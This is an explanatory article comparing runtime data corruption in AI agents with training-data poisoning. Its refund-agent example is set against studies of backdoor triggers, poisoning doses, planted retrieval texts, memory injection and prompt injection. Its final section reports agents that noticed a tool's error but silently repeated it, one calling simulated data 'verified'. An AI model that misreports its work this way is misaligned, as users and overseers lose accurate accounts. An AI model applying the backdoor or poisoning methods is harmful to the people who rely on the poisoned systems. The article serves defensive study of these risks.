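# False data at runtime: how AI agents act on corrupted records, and how this differs from training-data poisoning

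## What data an agent acts on, and how it becomes false

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service, reads what they return and acts on it. An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still do harm because something it read was false. Runtime is the period when people use a trained model, and runtime corruption is false data in what an agent reads during that period. The data may be false because of an attack or an error, or because it is out of date. Training-data poisoning is a separate problem in which someone plants data in a training set so that the trained model itself behaves wrongly.

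### The agent loop

A language model is a program that takes in text, called its context, and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on that context and on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Apart from some randomness in how the model picks its words, only the context changes from one use to the next.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. A surrounding program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

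Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. It can read the order database and send money. A customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The model requests the order record, and the database returns a line of text with the item, the price of $80 and the status "lost in transit". The model then requests the refund policy, which allows refunds for lost parcels. It requests a payment of $80, and the program sends it.

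Companies already sell agents of this kind. DeepL, best known for translation software, markets one that reads a support ticket, logs in to the customer's account and billing records through a browser, compares the subscription with the refund policy, and starts the refund. The business can choose whether the agent pauses for human approval.

No step in the loop checks the parcel itself. If the parcel has already reached the customer, the status line looks the same and the agent still sends the $80. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence by keeping the model, the prompt and the permitted actions fixed and varying only what the tool returned: faithful evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. Agents that kept receiving misleading evidence did worse than agents that received none.

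### Where the data comes from

Engineers usually fix the parts of an ordinary program before they release it, so someone can list them and inspect them. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, contrast this with agents, which pick much of what they depend on while they run. Nobody can write out the full list in advance. The routes by which data enters are easier to list:

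- Databases, such as the shop's order table. The agent may get a few fields with no sign of who filled them in.
- Retrieved documents. A search over the company's files picks out passages whose meaning is close to the query, perhaps from the refund policy or a courier's contract.
- Web pages, which almost anyone can publish. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave their agents a search tool that returned up to five results per call, each with a title, an address and some text.
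- Program output. The agent writes a few lines of code to work out a partial refund, and the number that the code prints enters the context.
- Sensors: a depot scanner, a tracker on the van, or the camera with which a customer photographs a broken vase.
- Stored memory, meaning notes that the agent kept from earlier conversations.
- Reports from other agents. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, a second agent returned a five-sentence summary of a document without the document itself, so the agent in charge had no source text to compare it with.

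The customer's message is also data that a refund agent acts on. The agent works for the shop, and the customer is an outsider whose claims may be untrue.

How long a false value lasts depends on how it reaches the agent. A false search result disappears when the session ends, while a false entry in a database or stored memory can affect every later conversation that draws on it. Jiang and colleagues classify attacks by whether the false data persists in this way, and the distinction applies equally to honest mistakes.

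Bad data also tends to look ordinary. A tool that crashes usually returns an error message the agent can recognise, but a tool that works properly on bad inputs returns a well-formed answer. Yang and colleagues point out that errors in a source or in another model's output can reach the agent as plausible results.

People worried about false sensor data and other inputs before language models existed. *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, Schneier on Security, 2025) starts from a cycle that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. An enemy who wanted to fool a pilot's radar had to overcome physical limits, using stealth or jamming. But anyone can write false text, and a faster loop leaves less time to verify it. This contrast is fair for deliberate deception but weaker for faults, because physical instruments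 can fail without an attack. In 2018, faulty sensor data led an automated control system on a Boeing 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, causing a fatal crash.

### Four ways a record becomes false

Deliberate falsification is the most familiar cause. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a man who used AI to make pictures of durians and other expensive fruit rotting or growing mould. He used the pictures to claim refunds without returning the fruit, then resold it. He did this on more than 100 orders, for goods worth over 16,000 yuan, before a court in Hunan province convicted him of fraud. China Daily (2025) covered another dispute over damage photos, in which the shopping platform's service centre said it could not determine whether the images were AI-generated. A refund agent that accepts photographs as proof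 of damage would very likely have less information to check them against than the shopkeeper who packed the goods.

Data can become false by accident. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $328 million spacecraft, because software from Lockheed Martin calculated thrust in pound-seconds and NASA's navigation software processed the figures as newton-seconds. The figures were correct until they were read in the wrong unit. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it read an order priced at 8,000 yen as 8,000 dollars.

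Some records were true and have gone out of date. Yang and colleagues planted the name of Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, in search results about who holds the office now. Agents repeated planted web-search answers that were once true, or easy to confuse with the truth, about two times in three. A page naming Scholz was correct when he was in office, so it can mislead a later reader without anyone tampering with it. In the shop, a colleague refunds an order at nine o'clock, but the agent reads a copy of the database that doesn't refresh until midnight, so at noon it refunds the same customer again.

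The fourth cause is a mistaken AI output that a person or program saves as fact. Fortune recounts that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. This error would become runtime corruption if the chat log were saved in a customer's file and a refund agent later read there that the airline had promised money back.

Agents can also introduce errors into their own data within a single task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Bolin explains that in an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary that became the input for everything afterwards. If the summary contained a mistake, the model kept working from it without the original text in its context. The current version encrypts part of the condensed conversation, so a user cannot simply open it and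 check for errors. Raghavan and Schneier see a tradeoff for agents that keep a history, because clearing it discards useful context while keeping it preserves any errors.

One of these causes can lead to another. Suppose a customer lies to a shop about a missing parcel. The sentence "The customer reports that the parcel never came" is true. If an agent shortens it to "parcel never came" in the case notes, it puts a false statement in the shop's own records, and a later reader can't tell that the claim came from the customer and should be treated with caution.

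Deliberate falsification differs from the other causes because somebody chose the false value. An accident may produce an $8,000 refund for a shirt, which even a crude limit would stop, but a fraudster has good reason to ask for a plausible amount, such as $80, that the limit would allow.

### False data and prompt injection

Much security work on agents concerns prompt injection, but a defence against it may not cover false data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions that someone places in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. The attack is possible because the shop's instructions and the database's reply reach the model as one stretch of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) states that an agent cannot tell instructions from data by position alone.

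That paper describes two defences. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the part of the context that holds data, or they can place a detector between the tools and the agent to block suspicious text. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives the wording of one such detector, which checks whether the untrusted text contains instructions that try to override or redirect the original task. Legitimate input and "ordinary content" do not count as such instructions.

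A detector that looks for attempts to redirect an agent's task should flag a note in the order database that tells the agent to ignore the shop's policy and pay a different account. It should pass the entry "this order was never delivered", which contains no command. If the parcel did arrive, the agent pays out on a false record even though the detector classified the entry correctly. Training the model to ignore embedded instructions does not help either. The fraud relies on the agent treating the entry as data about the order, and an agent that treats every tool return strictly as data will do that.

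One way to distinguish false data from embedded commands is to suppose that everything in the text is true. The agent should then act on a sentence reporting non-delivery. An embedded order to pay a stranger's account would still be illegitimate, because the person who wrote it has no right to direct the agent. False data is a problem because it does not match the world, and the agent cannot detect that by checking the text for commands.

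*AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which classifies the ways agents come to harm, separates the two for the same reason. Its misinformation category includes cases where unverified, outdated or unreliable information leads an agent to take an external action without validating the claim behind it. It also covers false information that leads an agent to pick the wrong tool, or one that impersonates the right one.

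Some real attacks combine commands with false statements. OpenAI reports that the most effective prompt injections now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In one 2025 example, an email about company restructuring asked for an employee's details and stated that the reader's AI assistant had full authorization to retrieve them. The request was a command, and the false claim of authorization made it look proper. OpenAI argues that detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its answer is to limit what a misled agent can do, for instance with a fixed cap on each customer's refunds.

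This overlap is mostly one-way. Effective injections increasingly rely on a convincing lie, so anyone defending against injection also has to deal with false data. But a lie about a parcel can mislead an agent without containing a command, so a shop that blocked every embedded command would still be exposed to it.

### What data integrity covers

Data integrity is the property that data is accurate, current and not altered without authorization. Several standard definitions are narrower. The glossary entry *data integrity* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers only unauthorized alteration. SNIA's *data integrity*, from a storage industry dictionary, adds a second sense that covers unintended alteration through physical or logical events, which would include the corrupted database file that forced the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights in 2023. IEEE's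 *Data Integrity*, from the engineers' professional body, also includes the correctness of stored values. The broadest definition, in Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, covers whether information is accurate, unaltered and consistent across systems and over time.

The choice matters for the refund agent. Each row below ends with the same false status in the order record.

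| What happened | Did anyone exceed their authority? | Was the entry true when written? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes "delivered" to "lost" | Yes | No |
| A customer falsely reports a loss through the usual form | No | No |
| A clerk marks the wrong parcel as lost | No | No |
| The courier finds the parcel after the clerk has marked it lost | No | Yes |
| An agent saves its own wrong guess in the order record | No | No |

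Only the intruder's action violates the narrow definition. In the other four cases, the record counts as intact under it, but the shop still loses $80.

There is a reasonable argument for using "data integrity" narrowly, to mean only that data has not changed. A computer can check this with a checksum, a short value calculated from a file that will almost certainly differ if the file does, but a checksum cannot show that the file was right to begin with. IADC's *Data Integrity* reproduces a definition from an industrial control standard, with a note that the term covers the constancy of data values, not the information they represent or the trustworthiness of their source. If the term also covers accuracy, someone might buy a tool that only detects changes and believe it ensures accuracy too. But an agent that is about to send money needs to know whether the parcel arrived, and it cannot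 learn this from the fact that a record is unchanged.

Age is the least obvious part of the wider definition, because whether a record is current depends on the question. A parcel record that reads "Lost, Monday" may always be true of Monday, but it misleads an agent that reads it on Thursday as a statement of where the parcel is now. The agent therefore needs the date along with the value, and some idea of how quickly that kind of fact changes. The price a customer paid for an order never changes, for example, while its delivery status can change within the hour. The 418 questions that Yang and colleagues used for web search are labelled by how quickly their answers change: 147 have answers that never change, 127 have answers that change slowly and 144 have answers that change fast.

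## How runtime corruption differs from training-data poisoning, and whether it is an alignment problem

In symbols, an agent chooses its action like this:

a = π(x; θ)

Here a is the agent's action, x is everything in its context at that moment, θ is the model's weights, and π is the rule that turns context and weights into an action. Training-data poisoning changes θ, while runtime corruption changes x and leaves θ unchanged.

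Developers get the weights θ by running a training procedure T on a dataset D, so θ = T(D). If someone slips a set of poisoned documents P into the data, the developers get different weights, θ′ = T(D + P). The agent then chooses π(x; θ′), even when every word of x is true. In runtime corruption, the agent chooses π(x′; θ), where x′ contains something false.

Either poisoned training data or a false record can lead the refund agent to pay for a parcel that arrived. In the poisoning case, someone has spread documents across the web that teach a model to approve any refund when the delivery note contains a certain odd phrase, and the shop uses a model trained on them. A customer types the phrase into an order's delivery note, and the agent pays out $80 even though the database correctly shows that the parcel arrived. In the runtime case, the database shows "lost in transit" when the customer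 already has the parcel, and the agent, whose model is intact, pays the refund.

An engineer can find out which of these happened by changing one variable at a time. If the agent refuses the refund once someone corrects the record, the fault was in x. If a model from a clean training run refuses the refund on the same text that made the shop's model pay, the fault was in θ. The odd phrase complicates the test slightly because it is also part of x, and deleting it would stop the payment too. But the phrase isn't a false statement about the parcel, and a clean model would ignore it.

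Security researchers call a planted behaviour of this kind a backdoor, and the phrase that sets it off a trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through typed commands, and found that the attack needed both the weights altered by poisoning and the trigger. Models without poison never issued the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

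### How much poison a training run needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look hard to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If the poisoning worked, the model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

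The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger marks visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. In earlier work, researchers assumed that an attacker controls about 0.1% of the training data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

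The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, though. *SilentCall* (2026) studied hidden tool calls planted through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Agents needed at least 750 poisoned examples to acquire the backdoor reliably, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of 4,500 examples of refusals, or about 90, gave the attack a success rate above 90%.

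Companies also train a model further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives realistic further training. Hu and colleagues tested this for their own backdoor. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The most effective poison looked like routine technical writing, such as a note about a software fix. In it, file paths containing a certain company's name required a command that downloads and runs a script, which the attacker can rewrite at any time. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with such a path, and the smallest did so on 13.1%.

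An attacker who gets only one attempt would do worse than 92.7%. The dose was also large, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, roughly 240 times the dose in the 250-document study. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to that study's dose, and the largest model's success rate was still above zero.

Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning that stopped working after clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. Preference training on data from the same public collection barely affected the backdoor of Hu and colleagues, at 92.0% before and 91.3% after. One plausible reason is that the collection concerns harmless behaviour, so it directly contradicts the first backdoor, which was hidden among refusals of harmful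 requests, but has little to do with the file paths in the second.

### How much a planted record needs

An attacker who corrupts x does not have to tamper with training. One target is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection before it answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts per targeted question in a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The system then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual queries.

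A planted text works only if the search finds it and the model bases its answer on it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. One part resembles the question, because the search program converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The other part states the false answer so that a model given only this passage would repeat it. Someone attacking the shop might add a page to the company files that begins "Can customers get a refund on a parcel marked delivered?" and then says they always can. Zou and colleagues point out that the attack doesn't change the training data of either the model or the search program.

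The planted texts' tiny share of the collection, five in 2.7 million, matters little because the search retrieves them when the relevant question comes up. A fairer objection to the 97% figure is that the model may have had nothing to weigh the false texts against. Korn (2026) notes in *Architecture Matters* that influential tests planted five texts and retrieved five, so the attacker's material could fill the whole context.

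Korn planted one document per question and varied the program around the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Some documents simply gave a wrong answer, to represent the outdated or mistaken entries that any company's files contain. Others gave the same wrong answer and added that many outdated sources get the matter wrong. The table shows how often each system gave the planted answer, counting only cases where the document reached the system and the system got the question right without it.

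| System | Plain wrong passage | Passage that discredits other sources |
|---|---|---|
| One search of ten passages, then an answer | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten copies of the model, one passage each, that debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Program that works through about 2,600 passages in pieces | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The debating system also failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when no document was planted. The other three answered about 92% correctly under that condition, so the large differences between them come from how they handle the false passage.

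An agent that can search again does much better than a system that searches once, but the extra steps give an attacker a new target. *KidnapRAG* (2026) describes planted documents that steer the agent's chain of follow-up searches. Attackers can study this chain because several commercial services display parts of their reasoning.

### Access, reach and repair

| | Training-data poisoning | Runtime corruption |
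|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way into data that developers will later train on | A way into something the agent will read; none if the cause is error or age |
| Who is affected | Anyone whose use of the model includes the trigger | Anyone whose agent reads the record |
| How long it lasts | Until developers train it out or replace the model | Until someone corrects the record and its copies |
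| How to detect it | Find the poison in the data or the trigger in the model | Compare the record with the world or another source |
| How to repair it | Further training, with uncertain results, or a new model | Correct the record and undo what the agent did |

The two kinds of access can overlap, because the same false page can do damage whether a model reads it in training or in use. Souly and colleagues, discussing threats to training, and Zou and colleagues, discussing threats to retrieval, both cite an estimate that an attacker could alter about 6.5% of Wikipedia. An attacker who targets training has less control over the timing, since months may pass before a developer trains on the page. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes a more direct way to attack training data. Publishers distribute some datasets as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed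 address and put new content there.

Poisoning can also affect fewer users than the table suggests. The trigger that worked best for Hu and colleagues was a company's name in a file path, so the victim's own computers would supply it and other users of the model might never notice anything. Ordinary testing would not reveal the poisoning either, because their poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard benchmarks.

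Neither defence protects the shop from the other problem. If the shop verified every order record, it would still pay the customer who typed the odd phrase, and buying a model with a clean training history would not stop it from paying for the parcel in the kitchen.

Repairing x is easier in principle, but automatic defences can introduce new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without planted documents, and with and without defences. The defences stopped some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before. No single defence covers every route of attack, either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which tampering with the retrieval step and corrupting the documents beforehand need separate defences.

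### Memory and reused logs

An error in an agent's stored memory is runtime corruption, although it can last like the effects of training-data poisoning. If the refund agent once wrongly noted that a certain courier never obtains signatures, the effect is much the same as if developers had trained the false belief into the model. But the model's weights have not changed, and deleting the note fixes the problem.

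Attackers can exploit that persistence. Jiang and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack in which someone with no access to the memory store inserts malicious records just by sending the agent queries, with an average success rate of 76.8%. In another attack, AgentPoison, planted records stay unused until a trigger in a later query retrieves them, so the backdoor is in x. Raghavan and Schneier assign contaminated context to a separate stage, operation, alongside training and inference. Separating out this stage helps estimate how long the harm will last, but for repair, memory still belongs with x.

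Runtime corruption becomes training-data poisoning when logs are reused as training data. If L is a log of past cases, the next model has weights θ′ = T(D + L), so anything false in last year's x can now affect the weights. Suppose a faulty scanner marks 2,000 delivered parcels as lost over one winter, and the agent refunds them all. The shop corrects the records in spring, then fine-tunes a new agent on the year's closed tickets, which still show 2,000 refunds for that courier and no complaints from the shop. The new agent may well learn to pay such claims without checking further, and it will keep doing so even with the corrected database.

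No attacker took part in this, and a fault may cause it more easily than a fraudster could. The thresholds in *SilentCall* suggest that a few dozen fraudulent refunds would have little effect on a model trained on them, while a systematic fault can supply thousands of consistent examples. This is an extrapolation, because those thresholds come from examples written to teach one hidden behaviour. An essay on Schneier on Security recommends keeping training data separate from a system's inferences and outputs. That would at least force someone to decide which tickets go into the training data.

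### How official texts draw the line

NIST divides attacks on generative AI into those on training and those on the deployed model, and lists what an attacker must control for each. "Training data control" means inserting or changing training examples. "Resource control" means changing documents or web pages that the model takes in at runtime. These correspond closely to changing θ and changing x.

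NIST's narrower category fits less well. It classifies PoisonedRAG as indirect prompt injection, its term for attacks that reach a model through outside material. Zou and colleagues, who developed PoisonedRAG, distinguish it from prompt injection because the texts they plant contain false statements and no instructions, so a detector for embedded commands would find nothing.

NIST also limits its taxonomy to attacks, which excludes failures outside adversarial use, "such as inaccuracy". A customer who lies to get a refund plausibly counts as an attacker with resource control, but the taxonomy doesn't cover a clerk who marks the wrong parcel or a status that has gone out of date.

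The EU's AI Act covers errors as well as attacks, but its wording suits training data better than records. As published in 2024, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, and lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. A false delivery status fits none of these well, because the model reads it correctly. The article also requires more general resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. That could cover a wrong record, and perhaps an outdated one, although a stale status may be consistent with everything else available to the system. For systems that keep learning in use, providers must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, a problem similar to that of reused logs.

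Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use a system) must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Under Article 10, training data should also be complete and free of errors as far as possible. The Act therefore requires accuracy explicitly for training data but only by implication for input data. A lawyer could argue that an outdated record is no longer "relevant". For example, an agent screening loan applications might read a record that still shows a debt the applicant repaid last month. The record is about the right person and the right subject, so the argument would rest entirely on its age.

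These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

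### Is it an alignment problem?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The agent that refunds a delivered parcel because of a false record does not appear to have this problem. It was trying to refund only lost parcels, and with the true record it would have done so. Its error resembles that of a bank clerk who honours a well-forged cheque, which we wouldn't call disloyalty. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, a definition that allows for honest mistakes about the world. By that definition, the false record is a problem for the security team or whoever maintains the database.

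The formula partly supports this. Suppose a lost parcel and a delivered parcel with a false status put the same text in x. Then π(x; θ) is the same in both cases, whatever θ is, so no training can make the agent pay the honest customer and refuse the dishonest one.

Before paying or refusing, the agent could also open the courier's tracking page, which might show a signature if the parcel was delivered and nothing if it was lost. Whether it does so depends on θ. Training cannot put the truth about a particular parcel into the weights, but it can affect how readily an agent trusts a record without checking it. Good intentions are no substitute for checking, because an agent that cares a great deal about customers with lost parcels will, if anything, pay a false claim sooner.

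Some evidence suggests that this readiness differs between models. Korn cites an earlier benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude models resisted planted texts markedly better than others. Korn's own results also show that a model's judgement can fail when a text makes unsupported claims about which sources to trust. The searching agent gave the same false answer almost three times as often when the passage also called other sources outdated.

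Developers already treat trust in inputs as part of how a model should behave. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to rely on a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and to show "appropriate skepticism" towards unreliable websites. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, gives tool outputs "no authority by default", so a model should treat any instructions in them as information.

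OpenAI's rule determines who may give the agent orders, so an agent could follow it fully and still believe a false record that the parcel is lost. Anthropic's guidance concerns truth, but it would not obviously protect the shop either. An order database looks like a well-established tool, and it is working properly when it returns a false status that a clerk typed in.

The false record is a data problem, and acting on it without checking the tracking page is at least partly a training problem. Whether the training problem is also an alignment problem depends on the definition. Under Christiano's definition, it is a lack of competence, since the agent was trying to help. Under a broader definition, where an aligned system reliably does what its users intend, it is an alignment problem. The label matters less than who has to fix each problem, because the shop cannot retrain the model and the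 model's developer cannot correct the shop's database.

### Can architecture supply integrity?

Raghavan and Schneier doubt that better training is the answer. They describe integrity as "an architecture you choose", not a feature added later. Prompt injection is possible, they argue, because instructions and data are mixed together, and attackers can imitate any text meant to separate them. Further training builds on earlier compromises without removing them, in their view, and a model can't verify its own integrity because the check would rely on the mechanism that is in doubt. They conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A smart and secure agent has to check everything slowly, because "AI itself can't be used for this".

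Korn's experiment is a reasonable test of part of this, since it changed the architecture and kept the model the same. Moving from a single search to a program that works through about 2,600 passages cut the success of the more persuasive document by more than two thirds. This strongly supports the view that architecture matters. It also fits the predicted tradeoff, at least loosely, because the safest design had to process far more text.

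The same results are evidence against the claim that AI cannot do the checking. In all of these systems, the language model itself compared the passages, and it was right far more often when it had more evidence to compare. Korn can't tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from outnumbering one false passage with thousands of true ones. Either way, a fallible model did useful checking. A system designed to resolve conflicts can also disappoint, as the debating system did, although Korn's version differed from the original and may understate how well the original works.

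The claim about further training is also too strong. It holds for Hu and colleagues' backdoor, but clean preference training switched off the one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, and Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

A reader who commented under the essay objected more generally to Raghavan and Schneier's claim that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. Hospitals and shops run on fallible people, but the public can mostly rely on them because they use second signatures, stock counts and limits on what one employee can approve. These safeguards are architecture too, so the objection makes the main thesis less pessimistic without refuting it. A refund agent that has a payment cap and must consult the courier before issuing a refund is safer than the same model without those rules.

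Architecture can guarantee less about a record than the word "integrity" suggests. A cryptographic signature on every scan would show which scanner sent the status, but, like a checksum, it would still be valid if the driver had scanned the wrong parcel. Raghavan and Schneier recognise this gap when they call for "semantic integrity", meaning checks on content and context as well as data, and ask how anyone would sign semantics. Someone or something still has to compare the parcel's status with evidence from outside the record and judge which to believe.

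## What models do when a tool or record is wrong

Before agents were common, researchers were already testing how language models handle false text. From about 2021, they put passages in the prompt that contradicted a model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) and recorded which the model followed. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou published ClashEval, which looked at questions a model could already answer correctly. According to Yang and colleagues, ClashEval measured how much models relied on a wrong passage and how this varied with the size of the error and the model's confidence in its first answer.

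An agent has more ways to catch a mistake than the models in those experiments had. It can search again with different words or check a calculation by a second method. The newer experiments test whether agents do this and whether it changes their answers.

### How often agents repeat a false return

Yang and colleagues gave 14 models three tools: web search, a second agent that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. They took correct tool outputs and changed only the part that mattered for the answer. For web search, another model rewrote the results so that a false answer fitted the surrounding text. An agent that looked up the first animal to orbit the Earth might find pages naming the monkey Albert II instead of the dog Laika.

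In each summary, the researchers replaced one main claim. *Attention Is All You Need*, for example, is the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its false summary described the Transformer as using convolution, an older technique, instead of attention. For code, agents had to evaluate 300 arithmetic expressions. The program multiplied or divided every number in its output by a fixed factor between 1.01 and 2, and on half the problems it also reversed the sign.

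The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent carries the planted false value into its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counted only on questions the model answers correctly without the tool. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
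| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate does not prove that an agent trusts its tools too much, because tools exist to supply what a model does not know. A model should normally trust a search result over its own memory about who holds an office this week. The override rate is a stricter measure, and it is still above one half for search. For instance, all 14 models knew about Laika, but several switched to Albert II after searching.

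The agents had some reason to accept the false answer, since every relevant search result gave it, and a person who found several pages naming Albert II might accept it too. Agents have less reason to accept a false output in arithmetic, where the right answer does not depend on any source. The four GPT models in the test solved 85% to 94% of the problems unaided, yet they repeated the false output on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

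Whether a false number comes from a tool or a user also seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same wrong arithmetic results as a statement from the user instead of a tool's output, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. There was no such drop for search results and summaries. The two arithmetic versions also differed in whether the agent had a tool at all, so the wording alone may not explain the gap.

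Longer tasks did not make agents more careful overall. In one task, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts, using a report from a second agent that had read the text. When the report was false on the decisive point, they chose the matching wrong answer 94.7% of the time. The override rate was 91.9%, although some of the answers counted as known were probably lucky guesses, since each question had only four options. In another task, six models looked up a fact and then calculated with it. Their accuracy fell from 98.4% to 19.8% when both the search and the code tool returned false values.

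### Absurd values

Agents repeat false answers more often when they are the right kind of answer for the question. Yang and colleagues also planted search answers that belonged to a different question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, and agents repeated these 12.6% of the time. Agents repeated invented answers of the right kind, such as a chancellor called Teslan Fengrave or the year 54543, 36.9% of the time.

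The arithmetic results follow a similar pattern. When the code tool reversed the sign of a result, agents adopted it 14.7% of the time, compared with 56.3% when the sign was right. They adopted 13.0% of false sums but 57.1% of false logarithms, which are much harder to estimate mentally. Even when results were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, agents adopted 24.5% of them.

These agents appear to apply simple tests, such as whether an answer has the right type or sign. The refund agent might therefore stop when a parcel's status is "11" but continue when the status is falsely given as "lost in transit".

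### Noticing an error without acting on it

Yang and colleagues had the full text of the reasoning that two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote before answering, and examined the runs in which the model repeated a tool's false value. On arithmetic, the smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and contained the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. So the models often worked out the right number, noted that the tool's number was different, and then reported the tool's number.

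Models rarely tell the user about the disagreement. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that repeated a false value included a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave most of those warnings, and without it the share is 1.5%.

The evidence that agents notice the error is more limited than the evidence that they do not warn about it. For the GPT and Gemini models, Yang and colleagues could read only summaries of the reasoning, and often had no summary at all. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of the arithmetic runs where it repeated a false value. The model may have noticed fewer errors, or the summaries may have left out its doubts. The "conflict" label also covers remarks about rounding and formatting, so the figure for correct values is more convincing. The analysis covers only runs that ended in the false answer, so it does not show how often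 doubt led an agent to the right one.

The instructions may partly explain why models repeat a tool's errors. The arithmetic prompt told agents to use the tool to solve the problem, and a model could interpret that as an order to report whatever the tool returned. Training may encourage the same habit, since a model trained only with tools that always work gets no examples of when to overrule them. These experiments did not test either explanation directly, and both could be true.

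In failed runs of longer tasks, by contrast, agents more often said nothing about contrary evidence than acknowledged it and carried on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found 68 in which evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action had appeared before the failure became visible. In 41 of them, no agent ever mentioned the evidence. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged, including one that noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7. The sample excludes runs in which an agent caught the problem and succeeded, so the true rate at which agents act on such evidence must be higher.

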